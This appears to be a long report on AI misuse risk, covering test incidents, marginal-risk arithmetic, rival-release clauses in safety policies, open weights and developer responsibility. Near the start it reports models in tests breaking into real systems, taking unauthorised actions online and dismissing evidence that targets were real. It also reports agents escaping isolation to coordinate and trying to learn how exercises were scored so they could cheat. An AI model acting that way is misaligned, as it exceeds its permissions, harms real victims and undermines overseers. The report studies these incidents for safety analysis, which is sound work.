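Anthropic at first treated the incidents mainly as operational failures. In September it also blamed the models, which had pursued their tasks recklessly and tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real. To check this, researchers restarted the most serious run from various points, with clearer signs that the model was on the real internet. The model acted much the same until the evidence was unambiguous. In another incident, the model stopped once it had worked out that its target was real, but it carried on in most reruns.

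Anthropic believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents. As is usual in such tests, the company had also removed the safeguards that protect its public products. It found that the filters on one of those products would have blocked the three incidents it studied closely. A model in a test can therefore be closer to causing harm than the same model in a public service.

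OpenAI had a much larger incident in July. It had given tens of thousands of AI agents exercises in breaking into practice software, and some of the exercises were impossible. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack the model-sharing website Hugging Face. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the exercises were scored so that they could cheat.

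The investigators had only six days at OpenAI and more than a thousand very long records to read. They left much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable, so the details may change. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the report, though METR says nothing else important to the conclusions was removed without a note in the text.

These tests already had most of what a harmful use needs. The models were capable, had the right tools, worked for many hours and had no safeguards to stop them. Only real victims were missing, and a network connection put them within the models' reach. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which AISI deliberately gave a Claude model internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online.

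The incidents also show that models' success on practice networks can carry over to real ones, but not how often, because nobody chose the targets to represent ordinary companies. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' work and found no other case as bad, but most of those runs had nothing to do with cyberattacks and many had no internet access. Dividing four by 481 million would therefore give a reassuringly low but almost meaningless rate.

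### What makes the gap wide or narrow

| Domain | What demonstrations have achieved | Nearest evidence from practice | What mainly remains in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Models beat experts on written tests | Beginners with AI did no better at completing the central laboratory tasks in 2025 | Practical skill, slow results, materials |
| Cyberattacks | Models take over a simulated network alone | A marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026 | Human defenders, good security practice, safeguards on the best models |
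| Fake sexual images | Anyone can make a picture from one photo | Thousands of images and videos of children found in a year | Filters on some tools |
| Cybersecurity tests | Models attack practice machines | Models broke into real systems | Isolation from the internet |

The most important difference is probably who does the work. In the laboratory, a beginner had to ask the right question, recognise a good answer and carry it out by hand, and could fail at any of these steps. An AI agent on a network carries out the steps itself. The biology gap might therefore shrink if models could operate laboratory equipment. Hong and colleagues note that their results don't cover models connected to such tools.

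The speed of feedback matters too. An agent often learns within seconds whether an action on a computer network worked, and can then try again, while a beginner whose cells die has lost days. The teenager with the clothes editor can see at a glance whether a picture is what he wanted.

Tasks also differ in how good the result has to be. In the biology trial, the assembled DNA had to match its target almost exactly. A network attack can succeed despite hundreds of failed attempts if nobody responds to them. A fake nude can humiliate someone even if it is badly made.

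One weakness of this comparison is that the studies measure different things. The biology trial measured how much AI added to what people could do with the web. The ranges measured what a model could do alone, with no comparison group. The IWF counted harmful material without knowing how much of it people would have made with older tools. These figures support a rough ranking of the domains, but not a claim that AI is, say, ten times as dangerous in one as in another.

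### Why an old trial tells us little about a new model

The biology trial ended on 22 August 2025. The newest models participants could use were GPT-5, for the last two weeks, and Claude Opus 4.1, for the last five days. Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026, and by the end of that year developers had released much more capable models.

The cyber tests show how quickly results can go out of date. AISI reports that no model could complete its expert-level exercises before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was still running in its July 2026 tests, failed every attempt at AISI's hardest range. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, came out in September and succeeded every time. Anyone who had tested Sol that summer and concluded that AI agents couldn't break into a well-defended network would have been wrong within months.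 Jumps like this are to be expected in long tasks, because small gains at each step multiply.

Some findings from an old trial go out of date faster than others. The wrong DNA sequences were the models' mistakes, and a new model may not make them. Hong and colleagues mention that specialised biology models had already become much better at such work since the trial. The participants' trouble in getting good answers may fade more slowly, as people become used to working with AI. Beginners will probably take about as long as before to learn to handle cells without contaminating them. The web-only group's results don't depend on the models, so later researchers can use them as a rough baseline.

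An old trial that found a large benefit would be more useful today than one that found none. If beginners did much better with the models of 2025, they would probably do at least as well with newer ones, unless safeguards got in the way. But if the old models didn't help, the new ones still might.

Repeating the whole trial for every new model would be impractical, since it needs about 150 people and a laboratory for eight weeks. A cyber range is far easier to reuse, at a few hundred dollars a run. For biology, a developer could repeat part of the trial. Hong and colleagues kept records of what participants asked the models, so someone with access to those records could put the same questions to a new model and have experts check the answers. If the new model did not repeat the earlier errors in sequences and materials, the old result would no longer be a good reason to think it safe, and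 a new trial with real beginners would be worth the expense.

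## How much risk does a release add to what already exists?

Some of the harm people do with a new AI tool would have happened anyway, because criminals, search engines and other AI models already exist. Marginal risk is the risk that the release adds, while absolute risk is the total. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) defines marginal risk as the difference from a baseline, such as a world where nobody has an AI model. Marginal risk is usually easier to measure, because a developer can compare two models without knowing how likely a disaster is. Other industries use the idea too. For example, a principle in European transport regulation requires that a new system be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art.

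### Working out the added harm

To find the added harm, Anterola and colleagues apply their expected-harm formula (attempts × chance of success × harm per success) with and without the tool, then adjust for the release form:

added harm = (harm with the tool − harm without it) × release factor

The release factor is 1 for a public service. It is lower for vetted access, because fewer people who would misuse the tool get access. It can be higher than 1 for open weights, because people can copy the model, remove its safeguards and build it into other programs.

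These invented numbers describe one type of fraud:

| | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Harm per success | Harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 1,000 | 2% | $50,000 | $1 million |
| With the tool | 3,000 | 4% | $50,000 | $6 million |

Releasing the tool as a public service adds $5 million of harm a year. Vetted access would add $1 million if its release factor is 0.2, and open weights would add $10 million if their factor is 2. The factor applies only to the added harm, because the original $1 million of fraud happens whatever the developer does.

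If the tool only tripled the number of attempts, it would add $2 million. If it only doubled the chance of success, it would add $1 million. Together, the two changes would add $5 million, because the higher success rate also applies to the extra attempts. A developer who estimated each effect alone and added the results would miss $2 million of harm. The same arithmetic helps developers choose safeguards. Account limits that kept attempts at 1,000 would reduce the added harm from $5 million to $1 million, even if the tool still doubled each fraudster's chance of success.

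### Measured numbers and guesses

Anterola and colleagues apply their model to cyberattacks. They estimate that a public service as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion of harm a year, but few of the numbers behind the estimate are measurements.

| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Total harm from cybercrime without AI, $500 billion a year | An outside estimate based on surveys of victims and spending on security |
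| How the total divides among ten kinds of attack | The researchers' guesses, chosen to add up to $500 billion |
| Extra attempts because of AI | Guesses, from 2% more for attacks on critical infrastructure to 20% more for password theft |
| Chance of success | For attacks on large companies, Mythos Preview's six successes in ten attempts on AISI's simulated network; guesses for the rest |
| Harm per success | Guesses, with the same value with and without AI |
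| Release factor | Guesses with no outside source |

The release factors matter most to a developer choosing between forms of release. Anterola and colleagues use 2 for open weights and roughly 0.5 for a public service with safety filters. For vetted access, their factor ranges from 0.001 for unskilled criminals, who rarely pass identity checks, to 0.09 for governments, which can pose as ordinary customers. These vetted-access factors are all less than half the 0.2 in the invented example. Using them, vetted access cuts the added harm from $67.9 billion to about $0.3 billion.

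Nobody has shown that real vetting works this well. An auditor would need to know how often identity checks accept impostors, how often users get past the filters, and how often criminals take over a legitimate customer's account. Some of these figures may not be public. The researchers therefore calculate how good the safeguards would have to be instead. To bring the added harm below $1 billion, the safeguards would have to cut misusers' effective access to about 1.5% of what a public service gives them. That figure is a useful target for an audit, though it depends on the same guesses.

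The researchers' only strong claim is that a public service this capable would add more than $1 billion of harm a year. That holds even if cybercrime costs the world only $100 billion, the low end of the outside estimate. But the claim still relies on their guesses about extra attempts and success rates. Nearly three-quarters of the $67.9 billion comes from high-volume crimes such as phishing and email fraud, and they had no test of what the model could do in those crimes.

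For biology, Anterola and colleagues found the data too sparse to set any threshold. They follow the method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), in which researchers estimate the baseline from historical rates, incident reports and expert review. Sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare that researchers have almost no attempts to count and can't calculate a success rate or typical harm. Experts can still estimate each step, but researchers can't check those estimates against real attacks the way they can for computer break-ins.

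Existing tests of AI models don't settle how much risk a release adds. Anterola and colleagues found no single test that covers the whole misuse pathway, can still distinguish between the best models, and has support from several organisations. Anthropic's own trials come closest. They measured how much a model improved people's laboratory protocols, and scores rose 1.82-fold with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97-fold with Opus 4.5. Anthropic had set a twofold improvement as its warning sign in advance. The next model, Opus 4.6, seemed slightly less helpful. The trials were small and came without margins of error, so these differences between models could be due to chance.

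### Compared with what?

The risk that a given model adds depends on what it is compared with. Anterola and colleagues calculate that a public service as capable as Mythos Preview adds $67.9 billion of risk compared with a world without AI. A model that never completes AISI's simulated attack would add $49.9 billion, so Mythos Preview adds $18 billion compared with that model. It adds $12 billion compared with GPT-5.5.

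| Baseline | What the comparison is good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Showing how much AI has added in total | Blames the newest model for harm that older ones already make possible |
| Search engines | Testing whether a model helps more than looking things up | Search results increasingly lead to AI tools |
| Existing open models | Showing what holding the new model back could still prevent | Grows more permissive with every open release |
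| A rival's model | Showing what users could get elsewhere today | The rival may improve its safeguards or withdraw the model |

The clothes shop would get very different answers from these comparisons. Without AI, a teenager with no technical skill could hardly make a convincing fake nude, but he can now find an "undress app" through a search engine in minutes. If the shop counts those apps in its baseline, its own unprotected editor may seem to add very little risk.

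*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes two kinds of baseline for measuring the risk a model adds. A "pre-AI" baseline leaves out modern AI, for example by allowing only the technology of 2023, while a "post-AI" baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. AI companies' safety policies are inconsistent about which they use. The Frontier Model Forum describes a similar choice between a standard fixed at one point in time and an assessment of the risk each new model adds.

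OpenAI bases its threshold for biological and chemical threats on how much a model helps a novice compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. If OpenAI keeps 2021 as the baseline, it can't approve a more dangerous model just because its previous one was nearly as dangerous.

Meta has moved away from a very demanding test. Under its 2025 framework, a model reached the "critical" level only if a catastrophe would not occur "without this particular model". Taken literally, that test could exclude two equally dangerous models from the level, each because the other existed. In the second version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the main test is whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe, although the older test remains in part of the critical threshold. Meta covers only harms that people can't cause with existing tools unless they have general-purpose AI, so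 it uses a pre-AI baseline. It also compares each model with a "reference class" of similar ones.

The same framework shows that a company can tighten one part of its policy while loosening another. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to such frameworks, quotes an older rule against releasing any "high" risk model externally. The rule that replaced it, in Meta's current framework, allows deployment if safeguards bring the risk down to moderate.

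### The argument for open models

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, made marginal risk central to the debate about open weights. They argued for judging an open model by how much misuse it enables beyond what people can already do with closed models or older technology, such as web search. Showing that someone could misuse the model isn't enough. For example, a model that explains something dangerous adds little risk if the same explanation is on the first page of search results.

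Their method has six steps, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists in its review of the field. The clothes shop could use them before publishing its image model's weights:

| Step | What the shop would ask |
|---|---|
| Specify the threat | Could a seller of fake nudes run the model without our website? |
| Examine the existing risk | How many such pictures can he already make with other open models? |
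| Examine the existing defences | Do app stores, payment firms and social networks already stop him? |
| Look for evidence of added risk | Is our model faster, cheaper or more convincing than the ones he has? |
| Consider how hard the added risk is to defend against | Would the tools that detect other models' pictures also detect ours? |
| State the uncertainties and assumptions | Are we assuming that he knows about the other models and can run them? |

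Kapoor and colleagues found that earlier studies disagreed partly because they covered different steps in assessing risk. They judged the evidence of added risk to be weak for several kinds of misuse, which does not show that the risk was low. They called for more measurements because both models and defences would change.

In 2024, the paper used automated searches for software flaws to show why marginal risk could be low, since defenders had dealt with earlier tools of this kind. By 2026, models could find unknown flaws and take over whole simulated networks, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was seeing attackers use cheap open models. The paper's method still works, but its 2024 conclusion about cyberattacks can't be applied to 2026 models.

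Researchers have also made some of the comparisons that Kapoor and colleagues wanted. The 2025 laboratory trial compared beginners who had AI models with beginners who had only the web, though it tested closed models. Other researchers have retrained open models for biological and cyber misuse and compared them with existing open and closed ones. But most evaluations still lack a systematic baseline, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models.

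Tse and colleagues use marginal risk to decide how much checking an open release needs. They recommend the most intensive testing and an outside audit for a model more capable than the best closed models, and only light checks for one far behind them. This saves small developers a lot of unnecessary work. It also means that whenever the best closed models improve, the open models behind them need less checking.

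### How small increases add up

The main objection to judging releases by marginal risk is that each one can look harmless compared with the one before it while the total risk keeps growing. If each of ten releases raises the risk by 10%, the risk ends up about 2.6 times what it was at the start (1.1^10 ≈ 2.6).

Suppose the original risk is $1 million of expected harm a year, and each release raises the existing risk by 10%. The first release adds $100,000. The tenth adds about $236,000 and brings the total to 159% above the original baseline, but its developer can still truthfully report an increase of 10%. Under a rule against raising risk by more than 20%, every release would pass if each company compared its model with the previous one. If they all used the original baseline, the second release would fail because it brings the total increase to 21%.

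Williams and colleagues compare this to a frog that doesn't notice its water slowly heating up. They report that the Frontier Model Forum, a group of AI companies, has also warned of "risk creep".

The blog post *Marginal risk is BS* makes a blunter attack. It describes a hypothetical biology laboratory so careless that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. Learning that another laboratory is equally careless wouldn't make that risk acceptable. A correct calculation of marginal risk wouldn't justify it either. If the two laboratories fail independently, the monthly chance of a pandemic is 1% with one and 1.99% with both, so the second adds almost a full percentage point.

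The calculation gives a stranger result when the risks are very large. In the discussion under the post, the author supposes that three developers each have an independent 80% chance of causing disaster. The chance that at least one does so is 96% with two developers and 99.2% with three, so the third adds only 3.2 percentage points. Judged by marginal risk alone, each developer has a better excuse the more dangerous the others are.

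Defenders of marginal risk reply that a developer can control only its own release. If withholding a model would prevent almost no harm, users lose its benefits for little gain in safety. The money spent on an ineffective safeguard could instead pay for a better one. A commenter on the post adds that people who build advanced AI believe their own contribution improves the chance of a good outcome, and don't usually justify their work by pointing to other dangerous developers.

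The reply works for a single decision if the alternatives are equally harmful, but total risk can still grow with each release. Developers could report two numbers for each release, the increase in risk since the last comparable model and the increase since a fixed date. The first would show how much added risk withholding the model could prevent, and the second would help regulators judge whether the total had become too high. Tse and colleagues similarly recommend that developers periodically check whether the cumulative trend calls for a different threshold. No company is well placed to check the trend for the whole industry, because it can't see most of its rivals' data.

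### When a rival has already released

Some companies' safety policies let them weaken safeguards in response to a competitor's actions. By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety policies, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six considered rivals' models, explicitly or implicitly.

OpenAI added its clause in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would even consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause itself is about safeguards. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable protection, OpenAI may lower its own requirements under several conditions:

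- It has rigorously confirmed what the rival did.
- It judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards stronger than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI reasons that the rival's release would have raised the baseline risk and limited how much OpenAI's own safeguards could achieve. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that the framework containing this clause was still the foundation of its approach to severe risks.

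Anthropic's clause became broader over time. In 2023 the company allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", and only after consulting governments. From October 2024 it could lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. It promised that it would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government for regulation. Anthropic replaced that policy in its 2026 rewrite. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), an assessment of AI companies by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, urges Anthropic to restore the commitments to pause that it backed away from in the rewrite.

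Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework applied similar reasoning to security against theft. It allowed the company to protect a model less strictly if the model's abilities weren't meaningfully different from those of public models with weaker security. Weaker security is easier to defend than weaker safeguards against misuse, because a thief gains little by stealing a model if anyone can download a similar one.

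For misuse, the argument depends on whether the people one company turns away go to the other. Suppose 1,000 misusers start with a careful company's model, which stops 90% of them, and a rival's equally capable model stops none. The careful company then weakens its safeguards so that they stop only 50%.

| What stopped misusers do | Successes with strong safeguards | Successes with weaker safeguards | Added by the change |
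|---|---|---|---|
| All switch to the rival | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Half switch | 550 | 750 | 200 |
| None switch | 100 | 500 | 400 |

The numbers are invented, but they show that the clause is harmless only if everyone switches. Williams and colleagues doubt that this always happens, because some people won't know that the rival's model is more dangerous and others won't manage to run it, especially if they have to install an open model instead of using a website. Someone misusing the models might also get more from combining two than from using either alone.

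Other harms grow with the number of users, even when everyone could already switch to a less safe tool. Suppose one company's chatbot sometimes gives bad medical advice. If a second company drops its protections, it exposes its own customers to the same harm. Those customers had no reason to seek out a worse chatbot, so the first one alone didn't put them at risk.

The companies would also have to measure a rival's model accurately. Anthropic couldn't say for certain whether its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold, even with full access to it. A rival may keep some of its safeguards secret, and its public test results may come from different methods. A company under pressure to release has a reason to overestimate the rival's capabilities and underestimate its safeguards.

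OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival would limit the damage, but the least careful developer would still influence everyone else's standards. Stelling and colleagues also warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry. Williams and colleagues note that the practice would look odd in other industries. For example, an airline would struggle to persuade a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had more passenger deaths.

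### Why open weights change the sum

A developer can open a closed model at any time but can't close it again. The release factor of 2 in the earlier example doesn't account for this, because it compares the harm in a single year.

Suppose the developer discovers after a year that its tool is doing more harm than it can accept. If the tool is a public service that adds $5 million of harm a year, the developer can close it, and the total added harm is $5 million. If the weights are public and add $10 million a year, the developer cannot end the harm by closing its website, because people can keep using their copies. After five years the total is $50 million, ten times as much. This assumes that the copies stay equally useful to criminals, although better tools may replace them or defenders may learn to cope.

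A developer that runs a model as a public service can count suspicious requests and correct a risk estimate that was too low. If it releases the weights instead, it can't see what people do with the model and has to rely on clues such as altered copies on public websites or misuse of similar closed models, so a bad estimate may stay uncorrected for years.

Safeguards inside the model are also fragile. Tse and colleagues report that retraining with a small number of harmful examples can undo a model's safety training, and that users can get the model to write those examples itself. Even harmless retraining can accidentally weaken the safety training. Some developers have tried to make models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but researchers have reversed this with as few as ten unrelated examples. As with the altered image models, once one team removes the safeguards and shares the result, anyone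 can download it.

Cost limits some misuse, because retraining the largest open models requires expensive computers that mainly well-funded groups can afford. Leaving dangerous material out of the original training data also seems to be a more lasting safeguard than safety training added later, because nobody can reactivate knowledge the model never had. But someone can still supply the missing information when using the model.

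An open release also changes the baseline for judging later releases. Once the weights are public, other developers can argue that their own similar models add little risk, even if the first developer comes to regret its decision. An open release can therefore lead to further harm through what other companies do in response, and the expected-harm formula leaves this out.

For these reasons, Tse and colleagues recommend treating an open model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, and judging it by what a well-resourced group could make it do after modifying it. They also note that developers can release a model in stages. Z.AI first let vetted security partners evaluate its model GLM-5.3, then widened access, and published the weights only after its safety evaluations.

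### Counting the benefits

A release can also prevent harm. Defenders can run open models on their own computers to look for software flaws and investigate break-ins without sending confidential data to another company. Researchers can inspect the parameters, which some safety research requires, and check the developer's claims. People can adapt the model to languages that large companies neglect.

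Anterola and colleagues leave defensive uses of AI out of their main calculation, so their $67.9 billion figure counts the harm AI adds without subtracting any harm it prevents. They then test how much this omission matters for common attacks such as phishing and email fraud, where they believe defensive AI is most advanced.

| Share of the added harm from common attacks that defensive AI prevents | Remaining added harm |
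|---|---|
| None | $67.9 billion |
| 25% | $55.5 billion |
| 50% | $43.1 billion |
| 75% | $30.7 billion |

If defensive AI prevented all of it, about $18 billion from more sophisticated attacks would remain. AI may help defend against those too, but the calculation doesn't include that.

In the invented fraud example, vetted access adds $1 million of harm a year. If the vetted users include banks that use the tool to prevent $3 million of fraud, the release reduces harm by $2 million overall. Open weights might help more banks, but they would have to prevent $10 million of fraud to break even and more than $12 million to do better than vetted access. A developer who compares open release only with no release would miss the better option of vetted access.

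The benefits of a release also need to be compared with what already exists. If several good open models are available, another may add little risk, but also little benefit for defenders and researchers. An assessment would be misleading if it counted only the added harm but credited the new model with everything people can do with open models.

The risk a release adds also depends on how well prepared defenders are and whether they get the model before criminals do. Tse and colleagues therefore include society's ability to withstand attacks when setting a threshold for release. That ability differs between countries, but a model released with open weights becomes available in all of them at once.

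If the shop put a money value on each effect of the clothes editor and added them up, the total would not show who gains and who loses. A thousand shoppers might each save ten minutes and the trouble of returning a coat, while one classmate suffers for years and gets none of the benefit.

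## When is a developer responsible for what others do with a tool?

If the teenager uses the shop's clothes editor to make a nude image of his classmate, almost everyone would blame him first, but it is harder to say how much blame the shop shares. Calculating how much harm a release adds doesn't settle this, because a company can share responsibility for harm that would have happened anyway. Philosophers have proposed several ways to decide, and courts have faced similar disputes over films, video recorders and internet connections.

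### Intending a harm and foreseeing it

The doctrine of double effect distinguishes the harm people intend from the harm they only foresee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* explains that, under this doctrine, it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good, even when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to the same good. Philosophers often illustrate this by comparing a pilot who bombs a weapons factory, knowing that people who live nearby will die, with a pilot who bombs the same people to frighten their government into surrendering.

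As a rough test, a harm is intended if the plan would fail without it. If the neighbours were all away for the week, the pilot attacking the factory would still succeed, but the other pilot's plan would fail. The clothes shop would be glad if nobody ever uploaded a photo of a classmate, whereas an "undressing" app would probably lose most of its customers if it worked only on people who had agreed.

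The app's maker might reply that he intends only to make money, and that the women's humiliation is a side effect. With enough ingenuity, people can describe almost any harm as a side effect. *Actions, intentions, and consequences* (Quinn, 1989) defends a version of the doctrine that deals with this excuse. It counts against any choice that deliberately affects a person in a way that will harm her, even if the harm is not part of the aim. Quinn objects to such choices because they treat the victim as available for someone else's purposes. The app's maker needs pictures of these women for his product to work, while the shop has no use for the classmate.

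In *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, François, Péran and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish a system built to do harm, which they compare to a weapon, from a general-purpose one, which they compare to a hammer. People can still hurt someone with a hammer, either deliberately or by accident.

Even so, the doctrine excuses a harmful side effect only if the good is important enough to justify it. Saving shoppers the trouble of returning coats would not justify a steady supply of fake nudes. The philosopher Michael Walzer, writing about war in 1977, added that people must try to reduce the harm they foresee, even if that places some burden on them. The shop, for example, might have to add a filter that annoys some honest customers.

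Critics object that intentions reflect someone's character but don't determine whether the act is right, since the classmate suffers equally either way. But intentions also help predict what a developer will do next. When a victim complains, the shop has an incentive to close the gap in its filter, while the app's maker has an incentive to leave the same gap open.

### When someone else chooses to do the harm

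In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré describe a man who throws a lighted cigarette into bracken. The flames are about to die out when a stranger deliberately pours petrol on them, and the forest burns down. Hart and Honoré think the stranger caused the forest fire and the smoker didn't. If a breeze had revived the flames instead, the smoker would have caused it. In their view, a free, deliberate and informed act by another person normally breaks the chain of causation.

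On this account, the teenager is like the stranger with the petrol, and the shop is like the person who only dropped a cigarette. But the argument works only if the teenager's choice was informed. A fourteen-year-old who thinks the picture will stay between two friends may not understand the consequences. The shopper who puts a silly hat on a friend's photo hasn't chosen to hurt anyone either, so the argument gives the shop little protection from blame for careless misuse.

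There is also an exception for people whose job includes guarding against the other person's act. In a 1948 English case, a decorator went out to buy wallpaper and left a customer's front door unlocked, and a thief walked in and took her jewellery. The thief had acted freely, but the decorator had to pay because the decorator had a duty to her to lock the door. The shop has a similar duty to customers whose photos it stores, so it can't escape blame because a dishonest employee chose to look at them.

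The classmate isn't a customer, so her protection has to come from somewhere else, such as a general duty of care or statutes like the 2026 EU and UK laws on sexual deepfake tools.

The free-choice argument also looks weaker when a tool has many users. If 100,000 people use an unprotected editor and one in 2,000 makes a fake nude with it, the shop can expect about 50 victims, even though it doesn't know which users will do it. Those users choose freely and deserve blame, but the shop should still take into account harm that it could have estimated in advance.

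### Designers as authors of use plans

In *Technical Functions* (2010), the philosophers Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas describe design as making and communicating a "use plan", a series of actions with an object that should lead to the user's goal. The shop's plan for its editor is that shoppers upload a photo of themselves, choose a coat and look at the result. If a shopper follows the plan and something goes wrong, the shop is responsible. The teenager has a different goal and has made his own plan, so he has taken over much of the designer's role.

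This account explains why a tool's presentation matters morally as well as legally. An empty text box labelled "change anything" suggests almost no plan, so visitors have to think of their own.

It works less well for a general-purpose model, whose maker offers it for thousands of goals and leaves the detailed plans to other companies. It also gives little guidance on how hard a designer must look for other people's plans. The teenager's plan has almost the same steps as the shop's, and he didn't need to be clever to think of it. A designer who knows that a second plan is obvious, and that the tool works equally well for it, can't reasonably claim to be responsible only for the first.

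### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote in 1980 about the "problem of many hands" in government. When many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum later applied the idea to computing, where large teams build software from parts that other people wrote.

An AI tool can have even more contributors, and most of them never meet:

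| Who | What they control | What they could expect |
|---|---|---|
| Maker of the image model | Training data, built-in limits, form of release | That some people will try to make nudes |
| Hobbyist who retrains the model | The changes, and where to share the result | What the new version is good at |
| Clothes shop | Catalogue, filter, user accounts | Uploads of other people's photos |
| Company that runs the group chat | Its response to reports | That some users share abusive pictures |
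| Teenager | Whether to make and share the picture | That his classmate would hate it |

Each of the others can blame someone further along the chain. The model's maker never saw the photo, and the chat company didn't make the picture. If everyone does this, the classmate may find that only the teenager will accept any blame, and the teenager can't stop the next case.

Responsibility doesn't have to shrink as more people share it. If two people push a car off a cliff, each is fully responsible for destroying it. But when several parties could help prevent a harm, they can't all be expected to take every precaution, so it helps to divide the precautions among them beforehand. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, proposes assigning them on four grounds: control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. The model's maker controls the training and can foresee general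 dangers, while the business that uses the finished tool controls who works with it and whether a person checks the results.

Teichmann's principle of control has an awkward consequence for developers who publish their model weights openly. He explains that the AI Act relaxes some of their duties because they no longer control what happens next. Ordering them to monitor thousands of private computers would be pointless, but they had full control until they published, and they chose to give it up. It would be fairer to require more testing from them before release, because they can do less afterwards.

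### How distance weakens responsibility

The scientists whose software proposed toxic molecules were far from any harm, because other people would have had to complete several more steps and could have changed their minds at any of them. The clothes editor does the only part the teenager couldn't do himself. A developer whose tool does a step the user couldn't do alone is more responsible than one whose tool speeds up a step that was already easy, even if both are equally far from the victim.

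A developer is also less responsible for a harm that is unlikely, but how much less depends on how severe the harm would be. A one-in-10,000 chance that a user will be embarrassed hardly matters, while the same chance of a deadly epidemic would be a strong reason to change the release plan.

A developer's responsibility can grow after release if it learns that someone is misusing the tool. Suppose the shop launches its editor after careful tests, and a month later a girl's mother writes to say that a particular account has made nudes of three pupils. Until then, the shop knew only that some people might misuse the editor. If it leaves the account open, it is helping a particular person whose behaviour it knows about. If that person then makes another picture, the shop is much more to blame for it than for the earlier ones, even though the editor hasn't changed.

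Developers often say that a misuser would have gone elsewhere. This is a good argument about how much harm a safeguard prevents, but a weaker one about responsibility. A getaway driver can't excuse himself by showing that the robbers could have used another driver. The philosopher Bernard Williams gave a harder example in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, hears of a job in a laboratory that develops them. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the work more enthusiastically. If only consequences count, George should accept. Williams thought it also mattered that George would be the one doing the work. Similarly, the shop would be the one making the picture, even if the teenager could have got it from another website.

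### Does it help to call something a toy?

In June 2019 the makers of DeepNude withdrew the app within days of it becoming widely known. They said they had made it for entertainment and had expected only a few sales a month. They may well have been sincere, but the app's only function was to make fake nude pictures of women, and the makers' intentions did not reduce the harm to those women.

Some features that "toy" programs usually have reduce the developer's responsibility. A student who shows a shirt-recolouring program to her class has a dozen users, knows them all and can switch it off. If she posts the program online and 50,000 strangers download it, she loses these advantages, even if she still calls it a toy. Calling it a toy might even increase the risk if it leads her to skip tests she would have run on a product.

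Researchers have a stronger claim, because a demonstration can warn people about a danger. But they can often publish the warning and withhold details that would help someone repeat the work, as the drug-discovery scientists did. The AI Act exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A shop that let the public use its editor couldn't claim this exemption just by labelling the editor a research demo.

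### What copyright law asks about tools with two uses

For more than a century, American courts have been deciding when a supplier must pay for its customers' copyright infringement. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, traces the cases back to a silent film of the novel *Ben Hur*.

| Case | What the company supplied | What it knew | What it did | Result |
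|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalem (1911) | The film | Theatres would show it without permission | Advertised it for that use | Liable |
| Sony (1984) | Video recorders | Some buyers would infringe | Sold them for home recording | Not liable |
| Grokster (2005) | File-sharing software | Most downloads infringed | Pursued users of a service notorious for infringement | A jury could find it liable |
| Cox (2026) | Internet access | Which accounts had infringed, according to 163,148 notices | Warned and suspended customers, but cut off only 32 for infringement | Not liable |

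In the Sony case, film studios argued that Sony should pay for selling the Betamax, an early home video recorder, because it knew that people would use it to copy their programmes. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Sony Corporation of America v. Universal City Studios, Inc* (1984), surveys showed that most owners mainly recorded programmes to watch once, later, and representatives of the main sports leagues had no objection to this. The court borrowed a rule from patent law and decided that selling copying equipment is lawful if it is capable of "substantial noninfringing uses". Sony won by five votes to four, after one justice changed sides.

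Grokster and StreamCast tried to rely on that rule. People could use their software lawfully, for example to share Shakespeare's plays, but a study for the film studios found that nearly 90% of the files available on one network were copyrighted works. The companies disputed the figure. The Supreme Court ruled that a company is liable if it distributes a product with the aim of promoting infringement, and shows that aim by what it says or does. The court did not decide how much lawful use a product needs for the earlier rule to protect its distributor.

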